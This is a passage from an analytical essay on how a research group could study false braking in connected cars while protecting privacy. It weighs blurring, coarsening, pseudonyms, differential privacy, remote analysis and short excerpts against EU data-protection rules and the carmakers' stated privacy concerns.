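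Motor1 reports that the leaked Volkswagen Group data covered 35 electric cars of the Hamburg police and cars belonging to employees of Germany's foreign intelligence service. Cariad blamed a "misconfiguration" and said that it does not merge data in a way that would let anyone create profiles. This does not protect owners if outsiders can merge the data. Złotowski (2025) told the European Commission in *Data leak affecting owners of Volkswagen Group electric vehicles* that, according to the group that exposed the leak, the data could be matched to the owners' personal details.

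The leak came from a manufacturer, so keeping researchers away from the data would not have prevented it. But every extra copy of the data also needs protection. *Your car's smartest features are opening doors for hackers* (McRae, 2026) reports research that traced more than a third of the software vulnerabilities in connected cars to external apps, websites and cloud services. A pool of volunteers would probably depend on all three.

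### What each safeguard costs in evidence

Blurring faces and number plates has little effect on the braking study, because researchers can still see whether the road was clear. It is a bigger problem if the group wants to run its own object detector on the images, or if the fault involves faces, as when a car brakes for a portrait on the back of a bus. Blurring programs can also miss faces. If a program misses 1 per cent of faces at random (an invented figure), a pedestrian who appears in 100 frames has a 63 per cent chance of being left unblurred in at least one. The group could instead write down what each clip shows and delete the clip. That protects everyone in it, but nobody could later check the notes against the footage, for example to see whether something recorded as a shadow was really a dog.

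Coarsening the time and place is much more damaging. Suppose the group keeps only the hour and the square kilometre of each braking. On a spring morning in central Europe, the sun rises by about ten degrees in an hour, so the group could easily confuse low sun with fairly high sun. It also couldn't tell whether the car was under a bridge or 500 metres from one. Disguising places and dates may not protect people, either. *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025) describes how researchers recovered the real locations and dates in a disguised dataset of 100,000 people's movements in Japan. For ethical reasons, they did not identify anyone.

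It would be better for the carmaker or an intermediary to calculate the useful facts before deleting the time and place, leaving a record such as "sun at 8 degrees, bridge 40 metres ahead". The group could still compare bridges and sunlight, but it could test only the ideas it had in advance. If it later suspected tram lines, it could not check.

Replacing names with pseudonyms barely limits the analysis, but it does little to protect a complete trace. Using a new code for each trip protects people somewhat better, but it hides whether a few cars account for most of the events, which the group needs to know. The group could not tell 60 brakings by six cars with badly aligned cameras from 60 brakings by 60 different cars. A code that changes every month might be a reasonable compromise.

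Thees and colleagues recommend safeguards with formal guarantees over the assumption that nobody will make the effort to identify people. The best known is differential privacy. Whoever holds the records publishes only totals and adds a random number to each one. The standard deviation of this noise, in a common version, is

√2 × (most events one owner can contribute) / ε

where ε sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 1, including or excluding any one owner changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most 2.7. If the group counts no more than five brakings per owner across all the totals, the noise has a standard deviation of about 7.

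Take the software update that doubled the number of false brakings from 30 to 60. Without noise, the difference of 30 had a standard error of about 9.5. With noise in both totals, this becomes

√(9.5² + 7.1² + 7.1²) ≈ 13.8

The noise shrinks the difference from 3.2 standard errors to 2.2 and lowers the chance of detecting a true doubling from almost nine in ten to less than six in ten. The comparison of bridges and sunlight would be unusable, because three of its four counts were 2, 5 and 9. But the noise does not grow with the number of cars, so it would make no practical difference in a fleet of 50,000 that brakes falsely about 3,000 times in half a year. A manufacturer could therefore publish totals that are both accurate and private.

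The group can also send its analysis to the data instead of collecting the data. Recital 22 mentions several places where the analysis could run, including the device, the manufacturer's computers and an environment chosen by the user or third party. An independent body could host the records in such a chosen environment, so the researchers would not have to trust the company they are examining. However, they would find it harder to look through the records for unexpected patterns. The host would also have to check every result, because a count of the times cars braked outside one house at 7.40 in the morning may describe a single person.

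For the braking study, the best solution may be to keep only a tiny part of each drive. Suppose the host keeps 30 seconds around each of the 60 false brakings and 30 seconds at each of 600 random moments of driving, and deletes the rest. The random moments show how often the sun is low or a bridge is near during ordinary driving. If the effects are modest, ten random moments per false braking give about 90 per cent of the precision of the full record. The university would receive five and a half hours of driving instead of 150,000 hours.

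Such short pieces are also hard to place on a map, because thirty seconds of driving will rarely include as many as five junctions. When Lin and colleagues used urban routes with 15 junctions, their best guess got 87 per cent of the junctions right, but with five junctions it got only 37 per cent.

The table shows what the group could still find out, assuming that it has applied only the safeguard named in each row.

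| Version of the records | What happened in one braking | How often, and whether an update changed it | Whether sun or bridges matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces and number plates blurred | Yes, unless faces caused it | Yes | Yes |
| Only the hour and square kilometre | Mostly | Yes | Poorly |
| New code for each trip | Yes | Yes, but not whether a few cars are responsible | Yes |
| Totals with noise from 500 cars | No | Roughly; only large changes | No |
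| Analysis on an independent server | Only if the host shows the record | Yes | Yes, for questions the group thinks to ask |
| 30-second pieces | Yes | Yes, with the total distance | Yes |

### Authorities, researchers and carmakers

The data protection authorities, EDPB and EDPS, want to keep the legal definition of personal data broad. Under the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that cannot itself identify the person. A university with coded braking records might then fall outside the GDPR entirely. The authorities urge lawmakers to reject this change, which they think goes beyond the case law and would encourage companies to look for loopholes, such as outsourcing some activities to appear unable to identify anyone. They also want to remove a provision letting the Commission specify when pseudonymised data stops being personal.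 In their press release (EDPB and EDPS, 2026), the Board's chair, Anu Talus, supports simplification "but not at the expense of fundamental rights". The Council has already sided with the authorities on the definition.

This caution may deter small consumer groups from starting research, because under a broad definition, using even a column of brake pressures requires a legal basis if a code links it to a driver. But the experiments support the authorities. If trying to put a name to a trace costs $2.24, few organisations that hold complete traces can claim that they have no realistic means of identifying people. The narrower definition would therefore help researchers less than it seems to. They would gain more from clear advice on when a short piece of a trace, such as 30 seconds, counts as anonymous. The EDPB is preparing guidelines on anonymisation and acknowledges that a recent court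 ruling on the subject has raised many practical questions.

Researchers could reasonably ask for a broader exemption for safety studies, because they can't get consent from everyone a camera films and a sample of only those who agree may be biased. The GDPR already makes some allowances, such as letting researchers reuse data collected for another purpose. But a loose exemption would also cover a carmaker's product development or an employer's supposed study of braking. The EDPB and EDPS welcome the Omnibus's new definition of scientific research but want it to require independence, a systematic method and verifiable, transparent results. A university should meet that standard, and a consumer group that publishes its methods probably would too.

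Researchers have a stronger complaint about sensitive data. The Omnibus would allow some incidental processing of it in the "development and operation" of AI. A carmaker that trains its braking software on street video might be covered if the video happens to show someone entering a clinic. An outside group that audits the software might not be covered, because it neither develops nor operates the software. The authorities have asked for clarification of the exemption's scope, and lawmakers could use that clarification to include audits.

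Carmakers can have honest reasons to cite privacy. A company that hands over street video without a legal basis breaks the GDPR and risks a fine of up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover. It often doesn't know who was driving, and customers may blame it if a recipient leaks the file.

But privacy is also a convenient excuse for refusing researchers access. *Automakers routinely share personally identifiable connected-car data with third parties, report says* (Smalley, 2026) describes an American study by Northeastern University and the non-profit Consumer Reports. The study found that 19 of 21 major carmakers collect their customers' private data and share it widely. Of 30 apps for connected cars, 28 sent data to at least one advertising or analytics company, and seven sent outside companies information that identifies people, such as names, email addresses or precise locations. Consumer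 Reports' *Your Car Is Sharing Data With Big Tech Companies, Study Finds* says this information also included vehicle identification numbers. The study does not show that any carmaker has refused researchers on privacy grounds. Still, a company that sends its customers' locations to advertisers would struggle to argue that sharing data with a university that has encrypted storage is too risky.

If a carmaker cites the privacy of passers-by, the group can test whether that is its real concern by asking for less data. Recital 7 lets the data holder anonymise the data or send only what relates to the user, so the carmaker can withhold the video and still supply the speed, brake pressure and pedal positions from the volunteers' own trips. If it refuses even that, passers-by are probably not its main concern. The group should also be wary if the carmaker offers to anonymise everything. Rounding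 every timestamp to the nearest day, for example, would ruin the study, and anonymisation would probably also make the ban on deriving insights apply.

A volunteer can complain if her own data is at stake. According to the European Commission's *FAQ Data Act* (2026), she does not have to go to two authorities when her rights under the Data Act and the GDPR overlap. But the EDPB and EDPS want lawmakers to clarify what data protection authorities are responsible for under the Data Act, so she may still have to ask which authority will take her case.
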